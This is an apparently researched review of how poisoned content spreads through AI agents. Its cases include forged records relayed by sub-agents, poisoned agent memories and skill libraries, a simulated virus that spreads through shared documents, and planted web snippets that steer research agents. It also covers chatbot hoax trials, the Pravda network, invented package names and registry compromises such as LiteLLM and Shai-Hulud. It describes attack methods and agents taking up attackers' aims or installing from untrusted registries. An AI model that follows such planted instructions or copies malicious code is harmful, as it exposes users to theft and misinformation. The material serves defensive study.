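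Part of the reason was that Haiku did not always report a warning sign. The forgeries lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. Opus mentioned the missing line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but only 96 of Haiku's reports mentioned it. Opus still gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases, so it was also less careful with a report than with the files. When the researchers used a different forgery with no such flaws, Opus was wrong in 175 of 180 cases even when it read the files itself.

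In a smaller test, two simple precautions reduced how often the agents gave the forged answer. Without them, the agents gave it in 15 of 40 cases. That fell to 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record and to 1 when the instructions warned that the store might be unreliable. Forty cases are too few to tell which precaution works better.

The aggregators in the chain had no other agent to contradict them. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates, mostly between three agents, in which one or more had read a false passage and none meant to deceive. The researchers counted how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent adopted that agent's answer in the next turn. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. It did more damage because it disagreed more often,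 causing 0.17 to 0.53 switches to its answer per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an uninformed agent.

Those figures would be well below 1 if read as a reproduction number. That reading is generous, since each agent had only two others to convince and a debate lasted at most five turns. With one misinformed agent in three, the debates were no more accurate than a majority vote among three agents that had never communicated, so the group's protection came from outnumbering the misinformed agent. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the agents decided by vote.

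### When copies look like confirmation

Outnumbering misled agents protects a group only if the majority has its own evidence. Write-back can leave the majority without it. For example, one agent reads a planted page and saves its conclusion as a note. A second agent finds the page and the note, agrees, and saves another note. A third then finds three sources that agree. This is circular confirmation, apparent agreement between sources that copied one another or a common origin.

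A small calculation shows how much difference it makes. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on a claim, and that each check is three times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Every independent check then multiplies the odds by three:

five independent checks: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1

five copies of one check: 3 to 1

The first result means the claim is 99.6% likely to be true, and the second means 75%. An agent that treats the copies as independent checks will think it has a 0.4% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 25%, about 60 times higher. If the original came from an attacker who would publish the claim whether or not it was true, it provides no evidence, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1 however many copies turn up.

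Wang and Mannby's tests included a forgery of this kind, in which several later files repeated the same false reading. In their own simple test program, strong models that read the files themselves never gave the false answer in 540 cases. When weaker sub-agents did the reading, the strong models gave it in 553 of 900. Codex, however, resisted the repetition in both setups. A likely explanation for the difference is that a strong model reading the files can see that they all depend on one another, whereas a summary shows only that several of them agree.

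Repetition seems to make this problem worse in groups of agents. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' chance of adopting a belief follows an S-shaped curve. This pattern underlies complex contagion, where contact with one believer has little effect compared with contact with several. Beliefs also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts tend to be in contact with each other. Several believers are most likely to have got the idea from the same source in these networks.

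### Copies inside memories and skill libraries

*MemoryDojo* measures how a poisoned entry multiplies in a single agent's memory over many tasks. It distinguishes persistence, where the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where it retrieves an entry that became poisoned later, for instance because the agent followed the malicious instruction and then saved a record of doing so. This distinction matters for any shared memory as well.

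The table shows how often poison reappeared in later tasks for an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain malicious instruction and the second is for one the researchers had tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Original entry only | Original and later entries | Later entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% → 37% | 32% → 50% | 8% → 13% |
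| Graphiti | 82% → 63% | 13% → 20% | 5% → 18% |
| Letta | 77% → 46% | 21% → 53% | 2% → 1% |
| Mem0 | 78% → 54% | 21% → 42% | 1% → 4% |
| Memora | 62% → 48% | 31% → 40% | 7% → 12% |

In the tasks counted in the last two columns, deleting the original entry just before the task would have left some poison in place. With the tuned instructions, these tasks made up between 37 and 63% of those in which poison came back. Deleting the entry earlier would have worked better, because some of the later entries would never have been created. However, the benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of what the agent saves, to prevent endless recopying. A memory system without that precaution would probably collect more copies.

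When the researchers loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into the memory before poisoning it, the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim fell for all five systems, to at most 5.3%.

A poisoned entry becomes a danger to other agents when it moves from private to shared memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied that step in groups of eight agents, three of them attackers, over three rounds. Its guard checks an entry when an agent writes it, retrieves it or asks to move it into shared memory, and when another agent tries to use it. The researchers measured damage as the share of the honest agents' final answers that both drew on poisoned memory and failed the task.

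With all four checks in place, the damage on a benchmark of long conversation histories was 0.9%. Xiong and colleagues then removed the checks one at a time. Removing the check on entries moving into shared memory raised the damage by far the most, to 14.5%. That makes sense, since an entry in shared memory can reach agents that the attackers never dealt with.

After each task, the guard used the benchmark's answer key to check whether the agents had been right, and adjusted its trust in the entries they had used. Few real systems would have this feedback. Without it, the damage in a different test rose from 0.1 to 16.3%. The guard also achieved little in larger groups. With the same proportion of attackers, it reduced the damage from 26.5 to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3 to 21.8% with 50. But the poison also spread slowly in these groups. In the unguarded group of 30, the damage was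 21.7% after the first round and rose by less than five points over the next two.

Coding agents can copy malicious code from existing programs into new ones. Some keep a library of skills, small programs they wrote for earlier tasks, and use these as examples when they write new skills. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, planted eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones and gave agents 153 programming tasks. For each task, the agent saw the five skills that most closely matched it and wrote a new one. Across six models, between 20.3 and 41.8% of the tasks produced a new skill containing the malicious code, raising the total number of malicious skills from eight to between 39 and 72. The agents never ran the planted skills.

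Wu and colleagues then ran the process for five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with skills the agents had just written. In one version, they deleted the eight planted skills after the start, but three of the six models stayed infected. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill kept rising, reaching 68%. A blocklist of the planted skills' names caught none of 275 copies, because the agents had given them new names.

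They explain the differences between models with a reproduction number of their own:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that an agent copies the malicious part of a skill it retrieves, q is how often tasks retrieve that skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive the next replacement. Because spread depends on q and φ as well as c, the model that copies most often does not necessarily have the worst outbreak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied more often than Gemma 4 (66.7% versus 60.0%), yet its outbreak ended as soon as the planted skills were gone, while Gemma's continued. DeepSeek wrote skills so specific to one task that no later task retrieved them, whereas later tasks kept retrieving the general helpers that Gemma wrote.

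Even so, the formula was wrong about DeepSeek. Using the researchers' measured values, it predicted that the outbreak would sustain itself, but it did not. The researchers attributed the error to crowding, in which DeepSeek's copies all matched the same few tasks and pushed each other out of the top five. The components of R can change as copies accumulate, so measuring them one at a time at the start may give the wrong answer even about whether R is above 1.

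The set-up also favoured the attacker in other ways. The agents had to write a new skill for every task, and the planted code came in a wrapper of comments and ordinary-looking program structure designed to make an agent copy it. Without the wrapper, DeepSeek's rate dropped from 41.8% to 11.1%. Telling the agents not to trust or reproduce such wrappers cut the rate to 1.8% or less for all six models in the main test. Self-spreading package malware, by contrast, contains its own copying code, so it does not depend on an agent's habits.

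### Simulated populations

Apart from the Agent Smith simulation and the guard's tests with 30 and 50 agents, the results so far come from single memories, single libraries and groups of at most eight agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked who infected whom in larger groups. It simulated communities of 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant that had a private memory. The assistants could not talk to each other and only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. Three of those documents were poisoned at the start.

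In 12 runs with four models, the infection reached between 60 and 100% of the assistants. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, so R was above the threshold of 1. R fell below 1 later, when few clean assistants were left. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant model, but the infection still reached 60 to 80% of the assistants in its runs.

The number of infected assistants rose in a roughly straight line, by about one every two time steps, unlike the explosive growth in Agent Smith. Tests in smaller groups suggest that limited contact with poisoned documents slowed the spread. Assistants that read a poisoned document took up the attacker's aim in 69 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were poisoned. Random pairing in every round, as in the 2024 simulation, creates far more contact than office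 work does.

There was wide variation around these averages. More than half of the infected assistants (53%) infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. In one run, a single document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and was the origin of 22 of the 30 infections. If real systems behave like this, a few poisoned items will do nearly all the damage, and checking the most widely read documents first, such as those in wikis, registries and feeds, would prevent much of it with little effort.

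These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary false claim. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took about 4,000 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost. The attack also relied on a server that restored the malicious text whenever an assistant garbled it. Nothing restores a planted false claim in this way, so it may fade as agents paraphrase it.

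Recovery gets much less attention than spread. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the infection again from the next document. Similarly, in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation*, a belief established in a population was harder to dislodge than to prevent. An S-shaped adoption curve would produce this effect, because an agent that gives up a false belief while most of its contacts still hold it is likely to be persuaded of it again.

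In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on how to repair the copies that descend from a poisoned entry, or on whether a repair lasts once the agents go back to learning from experience. They point out that one success is enough to demonstrate an attack, but showing that a cleanup worked requires checking everywhere the poison could become active again.

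That is at least possible inside a single company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one company from open environments, where agents from many organisations interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Failures in open environments appear at the level of the whole agent population, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

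## Field trials and audits: planted content on wikis and the open web

An editor who spots a false sentence on Wikipedia can undo the edit in seconds, but copies of the sentence can remain on mirror sites, in the bulk snapshots that developers download, and in search engines' indexes. Zhang and colleagues point out that these indexes lag behind the web. The lag protects agents if an editor removes the sentence before the search engine next visits the page. If the search engine visits before the removal, agents can keep receiving the sentence after it is gone from Wikipedia.

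### Snapshots and hoaxes

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that a false edit can do damage even if it doesn't last long. Wikipedia published a snapshot of its articles twice a month and copied them in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when an article would be copied and edit it shortly before. If snapshots are 15 days apart, a half-hour edit made at a random time has only about a 1 in 720 chance of being in the next one.

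Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles in this way, based on the snapshots' timing and how quickly editors undo bad edits. They made no such edits themselves. They suggested copying the articles in random order or delaying each snapshot's release to include later corrections. It isn't clear whether the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has adopted either fix, so the 6.5% is best read as an estimate for 2023.

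Their main concern was training data, but a stored copy of Wikipedia can also serve as a retrieval corpus, as it did in the PoisonedRAG tests. A system that searches such a copy will keep retrieving the false version until its operator downloads a newer copy.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, meaning entire articles about things that don't exist, and found that most were short-lived. Editors flagged about nine in ten almost immediately, while about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. The rare survivors matter most because they can account for most of the time that hoaxes spend online. Suppose, hypothetically, that of 100 hoaxes, 90 last an hour, nine last a day and one lasts a year. That one is online for 8,760 hours, and the other 99 for a combined 306 hours.

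Careful reading does not reliably catch the hoaxes that survive. When Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a genuine article, the participants picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The survival figures also understate the problem, because they cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. In 2022, editors of Chinese Wikipedia learned that one contributor had written hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, some of which had gone unnoticed for a decade.

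A hoax on an obscure subject used to have few readers, but an agent with a question about that subject will find it easily and may find nothing else.

### A sentence on a popular page

An attacker can also add text to a page that agents already read. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by altering agents' search results. For each topic, they chose the user-written page that an agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the end of its snippet. The agents saw the altered snippet only when their own searches returned the page. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports.

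| Agent | One page altered: agent retrieved it | One page altered: report mentioned the invention | Three pages altered: report mentioned the invention | Three full threads altered: report mentioned the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that the attack succeeded 20 to 40% of the time on suitable topics. That range matches the rates for one altered page. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38 to 51%, which counts only the runs where the agent retrieved the altered page.

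Triedman also put the cost at two cents per run, which covers running an agent to test which pages it reads and whether the planted sentence works. The couple of hundred dollars he mentioned would pay for about 10,000 of these tests, and posting the comment afterward is free.

The last column of the table comes from a test where the agents read whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of each thread, at most 4% of the text the agent retrieved. The attack still worked in a fair number of runs, because none of the three agents judged the parts of a page separately.

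Success depended on the topic. STORM always mentioned the invented service when it retrieved the altered page on alternatives to the AAA, an American roadside-assistance club, but it never mentioned the invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, which seems likely, but each topic had too few questions to be sure. The attack on weight-loss supplements failed because no agent retrieved the page that the researchers had chosen.

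The simulation did not include moderators, who might have deleted the comment before any search engine indexed it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long such comments survive. They cite research on Reddit that found that well-organised communities moderate themselves much more, while others consistently upvote unreliable content.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements changed their rules and said people were already trying this on their groups. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from such groups. Co-STORM retrieved an altered snippet for 99 of them and recommended an invented compound in 46 reports, or 10%. The rate was probably lower because the questions were varied, which made it harder for one page to come up for many of them.

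Filters did badly at detecting the planted content. One common kind flags garbled text, but the planted sentences were more fluent than real Reddit comments, so it would have removed the real comments first. Comparing a poisoned report with a clean one on the same question didn't expose the poisoning either, because they differed less than two clean reports on the same topic usually do.

Blocking all user-written sites stops the attack. It lowered the average quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the abstract says that it degrades the reports. The agent also read fewer pages per question, about 10 instead of 12.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that these measures largely miss the value of first-hand experience. They may be right, but then the full loss from blocking has not been measured. That loss is presumably greater for a question about brunch than for one about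 an unapproved drug, where blocking seems worthwhile.

### Invented facts on the live web

Zhang and colleagues thought it unethical to put false claims on the live web, so they couldn't attack commercial agents. Others have published invented facts and observed how commercial chatbots handled them.

The longest of these trials concerns bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up. In the spring of 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the condition real but relatively rare by that April. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some prompts named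 the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the trial to show how web text gets into training data. But chatbots repeated the claim within weeks, so the early answers almost certainly came from live search, as with the BBC reporter's hot-dog page. Later answers could have come from either live search or training data.

The preprints should have been easy to reject. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that the text said the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. This is level 1 of the Verification Boundary, since the document refutes itself. But a chatbot that retrieves only a search snippet, or only the blog posts, would miss these signs.

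She also says that when she described the symptoms, the chatbot always suggested other conditions first, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. The published accounts give no count of questions and answers, so the trial shows that a chatbot can suggest bixonimania but not how often it does.

One preprint, credited to the invented researchers Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), went up on 6 May 2024. The server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, three days after the journal *Nature* reported on the experiment. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers around then.

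By that time the medical journal *Cureus* had published a paper on dark circles around the eyes that cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted it on 30 March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and noted that its authors disagreed with the retraction (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. She didn't measure this, but if she is right, it is a case of circular confirmation in which people did some of the copying.

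The hot-dog trial was much shorter. Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter, spent about 20 minutes on his page in February 2026. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude reportedly wasn't fooled, but that Google's AI Overviews were still repeating the claim when the newsletter came out on 24 February, after the BBC had exposed the hoax. Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When a Scientific American host searched for them while interviewing him, the AI Overview described two of them as real.

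A Business Insider reporter later tried to take Germain's hot dog eating title with a page of her own, and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes her failure to the BBC article, which repeated his claim while saying it was false, and to several blog posts that also repeated it. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim more prominent in search, and his page alone explains only the answers from the first day or so, before the coverage began.

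Neither trial followed the chatbots' answers systematically over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer. It asked several chatbots about false claims already in circulation and found 39 major errors in five months. In some cases the chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, and in others they were still wrong. So corrections often work, but only if someone publishes them and the chatbot finds them.

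Companies seriously use the tactic that Germain used as a joke. He cites a study which found that when people ask for the best product of some kind, about 44% of the time ChatGPT cites a list in which the company that published it ranks itself first. Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers*. In October, Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools for publishing shared pages and web apps, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*.

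These measures may be having some effect. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first. Of the AI answers that did cite such a list, 83% did not mention the company. Citation counts like the 44% can therefore greatly overstate how often chatbots repeat the claim a page was written to spread.

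### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning on the open web is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder notes that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network published so much for so few readers, observers suspected that the articles were meant for machines. The Axios report *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes a warning to that effect from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

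In March 2025 the news-rating firm NewsGuard published an audit in which chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test the following month and found a rate of 5%. They attribute even that to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
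|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in three ways: neutrally, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% |

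The phrasing of the questions probably explains much of the gap. A chatbot may reject a false story when asked whether it is true, but still write it up when asked for an article about it. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions and mixed answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as disinformation.

Their own test has weaknesses too. The five questions they took from NewsGuard had been public for about six weeks, which gave developers time to fix the answers and fact-checkers time to publish articles about the claims. The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they are weak evidence of how chatbots would handle other claims.

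Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, or topics on which there is little else to cite, based on which questions led to the citations. Chatbots cited Pravda in 34 answers, or 8% of the total. None of these answers were to the three questions on widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Chatbots cited Pravda in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

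But those citations don't explain the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim and never cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim. Gemini may have read pages that it didn't cite, learned the claims in training, or guessed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out guessing.

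The two sides also mean different things by grooming. Alyukov and colleagues mostly treat it as an attempt to get false claims into training data. NewsGuard, as Meduza (2025) quotes it, accused the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which would include live search. Poisoning works through data voids in live search, so the two explanations are compatible there. A planted page does best where it has no competing pages, as in the laboratory.

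Alyukov and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until it appears in search results, after which chatbots repeat it. The evidence supports Alyukov and colleagues' view that the problem is small for ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that the network is harmless where it is the only source.

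Fact-checks can also fill these voids. In November 2025 a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (2025) put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, in a check the writer calls anecdotal. Both chatbots said the stories in the questions were false and linked to fact-checkers. The 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard was also fairly reassuring, but it used only false stories that NewsGuard already knew about, so it could not show how chatbots handle one that nobody has yet debunked.

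### From answers to actions

These audits test what simulations must leave out, such as real search rankings and commercial products whose inner workings are secret. Germain's page showed that a new claim on a little-visited website can reach ChatGPT's users within a day, which a test on a private copy of the web could not have revealed.

These results are harder to apply to agents. Auditors choose questions about known false claims, whereas agents write their own searches, most of which will not turn up a planted page. Nobody has measured how often the searches that agents make in ordinary work mislead them. If the rate were 5% per search, as it was for questions about known propaganda, and each search were independent, an agent making 20 searches for a task would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being misled at least once.

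Hedged answers are another difficulty. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader can leave such a question open, but an agent that has to decide whether to install a package or block an address can't always do so. It may also express caution and then fail to act on it, as in some of Shmueli's runs.

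Auditors would need to record actions as well as answers, much as Pandex recorded installations of its harmless packages.

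## Incident records: package and skill registries

Incident reports from package registries describe real attacks, and because registries log uploads and count downloads, the reports are closer to a record of actions than audits of chatbots' answers are. Malware in a package often runs as soon as a machine installs it, so the attack can work without an agent believing a false claim.

### From one upload to many installations

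A project that uses an npm or PyPI package lists the versions it will accept, often as a range. In npm, the range ^2.2.0 accepts any version from 2.2.0 up to but not including 3.0.0, and the installer normally picks the newest one that fits. Projects get bug fixes this way without anyone editing the list, but a malicious version published within the range can also reach them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in May 2026 attackers raised one package's version number from 2.2.0 to 2.4.0 so that projects with a permissive range would fetch the malicious version at their next installation.

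Packages also install other packages. LiteLLM is a Python library that passes requests to different companies' language models. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, several popular tools for building agents, including CrewAI, DSPy and OpenHands, install LiteLLM. A poisoned version can therefore reach agents whose developers never chose to install LiteLLM.

A lock file prevents surprise updates. It records the exact version of each package along with a checksum of its contents, and the installer accepts nothing else until someone updates the file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the first of two LiteLLM compromises that year, suggests how many installations lack this protection. People and machines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions were up for 152 minutes and had over 119,000 downloads:

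119,000 / (1,700 × 152) ≈ 46%

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the newest available version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic that day matched the weekly average.

### When an agent does the installing

A developer who installs a package by hand may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar download address. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents follow a project's setup instructions without questioning them. The agents did worst when the instructions pointed to an untrusted registry, installing packages from it almost every time. Yet the same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security prompt, combined with a program that checks the name, source and version before anything runs, closed most of the gap between the attacks the models could recognise and those they caught during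 setup.

Such a check has to cover more than install commands. *YUL* (2026) points out that coding agents often write version numbers directly into a project's files. Some of these files, such as those that control automated builds on GitHub, involve no install command. The versions are often out of date and may have known vulnerabilities. An agent that writes an old version number from memory would at least have avoided a malicious release published that morning, while a plain install command gets the newest version.

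### Package names that models invent

Attackers can also register package names that language models invent, a tactic called slopsquatting. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the term in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker can find the persistent names by asking models the same questions that developers ask.

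Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Churilov first reported 4.6 to 6.1%, but that count included many correct lines of code that used a real package under its internal name. Both ranges are near the 2024 average for commercial models. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov extracted names from the code.

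Neither test let the model look anything up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval cut the package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. An agent could also check that a package exists in the registry, but as Spracklen and colleagues note, that check fails once an attacker has registered the name.

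All five models Churilov tested generated the same 104 nonexistent package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering one of them. A typical name on that list came up about 26 times in 199,840 responses, or once in about 7,700. Any one developer would rarely see it, but the occurrences might add up across everyone who asks models for code. Attackers can't register some of the names. An earlier version of the list had more than 100 PyPI names, and PyPI's naming rules and list of banned names left 41 of them open to registration.

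Attackers seem to register few of the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, which may belong to researchers or to developers who liked the name. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

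The names that Pandex found in documentation drew installations within minutes, so such a name can be dangerous once registered, even if few attackers register one. But the best-documented damage so far comes from attackers who take over packages that people already use.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

The first compromise of LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner. On 19 March 2026, attackers redirected version labels in one of Trivy's code repositories to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious code stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing key, which the attackers used to publish two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

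InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with discovering the attack. Because of a mistake by the attackers, their malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the malware otherwise. That may be too pessimistic, since outside researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware, but the first report still took 79 minutes to arrive.

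The published figures conflict. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were up for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ reports over 40,000 downloads. PyPI reports an exposure window of 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the servers and published a timeline.

After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones. That did not prevent the second compromise, in October, because the attacker took over LiteLLM's own system for publishing releases.

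*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. In October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token that gave full control of all LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The agents had needed a token to propose code changes, and someone had given them the account owner's.

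The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, started a release with one and approved it with the other. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases. LiteLLM's first report, quoted in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), described the attacker as getting past "multiple independent security controls". The controls were hardly independent, since, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, the owner's token would have let the attacker switch off the approval rule anyway.

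| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A publishing key stolen through Trivy | A leaked key that staff had not revoked |
| Exposure window on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads of malicious versions | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Who noticed | An outside researcher; 13 users reported it to PyPI | LiteLLM's staff knew after nearly 80 minutes |
| Withdrawal | PyPI blocked the versions, then deleted them with LiteLLM's help | The PyPI release was frozen first; ready-made Docker images stayed up for about another hour |

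The October release was downloaded about 480 times a minute, compared with about 780 in March, possibly because more users had pinned the package to a specific version after the first attack. But the October count comes from the security company Wiz rather than PyPI, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Some people who install packages also publish them. Malware that steals their publishing keys can poison their packages and spread to the people who install those. The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated this cycle. Unit 42 says the worm and most of the waves that followed began with stolen or phished credentials. It considers Shai-Hulud the point at which attacks on npm went from a nuisance to a serious threat.

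The worm spreads only through victims who can publish packages, so its reproduction number depends on how many packages they maintain and how many other maintainers install them. A single account can be enough for a large outbreak. On 19 May 2026, attackers using a later version of the worm took over one maintainer's account and published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, which is less time than it took for the first report about LiteLLM to reach PyPI.

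Later versions also targeted coding agents. In late April 2026, a wave that hit four packages for SAP developers collected configuration files for Anthropic's Claude. It also added files to victims' repositories, including settings for Claude's coding agent. These changes appeared under Claude's name, with a message about updating dependencies. Projects that use coding agents may get many genuine changes like these, so a reviewer could easily approve the malicious ones.

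Cleaning a machine that installed a poisoned package can be risky. In a wave of attacks that began with the compromise of TanStack's packages in May, the malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Victims who followed the usual advice and revoked the token first could lose those files.

### Skills and plugins

ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills for the OpenClaw agent, let anyone publish with a GitHub account that was at least a week old. In early February 2026, the security company Koi disclosed a malware campaign there called ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers gave their skills names resembling popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings, which made them rank above the genuine skills. Some of the malware stole passwords, cryptocurrency and API keys for language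 models.

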